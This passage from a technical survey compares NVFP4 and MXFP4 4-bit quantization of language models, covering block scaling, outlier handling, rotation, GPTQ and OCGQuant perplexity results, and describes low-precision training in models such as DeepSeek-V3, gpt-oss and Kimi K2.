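Both formats store each value as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, and multiply it by the block's scale. If the largest value in an NVFP4 block is 60, the scale is about 10 and everything below 2.5 rounds to zero, but this affects only the other 15 values in the block. Even if the six outlier dimensions of the 6.7-billion-parameter Fairseq model each fell in a different block, they would coarsen the rounding of only 90 other dimensions, or about 2% of the total.

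In MXFP4, an outlier affects up to twice as many neighbours, and the scale is less exact because it must be a power of two. For a block whose largest value is 60, the nearest options are 8 and 16. A scale of 8 can't represent anything above 48, while a scale of 16 rounds the 60 to 64 and makes the steps for the other values wider than necessary. Egiazarian and colleagues found that MXFP4 lowered accuracy by roughly 10% in relative terms.

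Rotation helps MXFP4, but they show that it tends to hurt NVFP4 under plain rounding. Unrotated activations roughly follow a Laplace distribution, with many values near zero and a few large ones, and rotation makes them approximately normal. If values below a fraction δ of the block's maximum round to zero, then for a large block of G values, the share of the signal that survives shrinks like G^(−δ) for the Laplace distribution and like G^(−δ²) for the normal one, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since δ² is smaller than δ, rotation preserves more of the signal in large blocks. In small blocks, the unrotated values have lower error, and rotation also loses the accurate storage of the largest value.

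A version of GPTQ that rotates each block separately brought MXFP4's accuracy to within 1 or 2% of NVFP4's. With the best methods, large models kept up to 98 or 99% of their 16-bit accuracy in both formats.

Outliers still do some harm inside the blocks. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OCGQuant*, rearranged the feature dimensions so that each outlier shares its block with the 15 dimensions that have the smallest values. Rounding those values to zero loses little. The table shows how much NVFP4 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text when both weights and activations were quantized.

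| Model | 16-bit perplexity | Plain rounding | OCGQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.81 | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.67 | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.72 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.60 | 5.4% | 2.9% |

Neither column shows a steady trend with size. Rearranging the dimensions and using GPTQ for the weights removes nearly all of the rise in Qwen3 1.7B but less than a third of it in the two Llama models. Much of the remaining loss may come from having so few values to round to. The result for Qwen3 1.7B probably looks better than it is, because Yao and colleagues calibrated on text from the same collection as the test text. On six other tests, the model's accuracy still fell from 62.3% to 58.6%.

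They also tested QuaRot in NVFP4. It gave higher perplexity than plain rounding in two of four models and lower perplexity in the other two, so rotation doesn't always make perplexity worse.

### Models trained for low precision

All the methods above quantize a finished model. Several developers of very large models instead prepare for low precision during training.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, largely in FP8. According to its technical report (2024), each group of 128 activations shares a scale, as does each 128 by 128 block of weights, and sensitive parts such as the normalisation layers stayed in higher precision. In two smaller test models, the FP8 training loss stayed within 0.25% of the bf16 loss.

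OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) describes a final stage of training with the experts' weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Those weights make up more than 90% of the parameters, so the larger model, with 117 billion parameters, fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. OpenAI recommends keeping activations in 16 bits, so the very large activations Chen and colleagues measured in gpt-oss-20b are never rounded to 4 bits.

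Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training for Kimi K2 Thinking (2025), which has about a trillion parameters. Moonshot stored the experts' weights as 4-bit integers and did not quantize the activations. It published benchmark results only for the 4-bit version, so outsiders can't calculate how much quantization changed the scores.

These releases show that models of this size can work well in low precision. Because the developers trained the weights to tolerate rounding, the releases don't show that an ordinary 16-bit model with as many parameters would work well after the same rounding. The 4-bit releases also avoid rounding activations, which is harder than rounding weights.

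Training with 4-bit weights and activations from the start still gives a measurably higher loss than bf16 training. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) followed outliers through such runs in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*. Large values moved between dimensions early in training, then settled in a small, fixed set. Replacing softmax attention with linear attention made the overall distribution milder, but individual blocks still contained extreme values. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens, the gap in loss to bf16 fell from 0.94% to 0.58% when they corrected rounding errors in the persistent outlier dimensions and kept a few sensitive operations in higher precision.

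Dong and colleagues also cite a larger run in which NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss was about 1% higher than with bf16 for most of training, and the gap widened to 1.5% as the learning rate fell. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw post-training quantization error grow as the learning rate fell too, but NVIDIA's model had been adapting to 4-bit rounding throughout training, so adaptation alone doesn't prevent the loss gap from widening.
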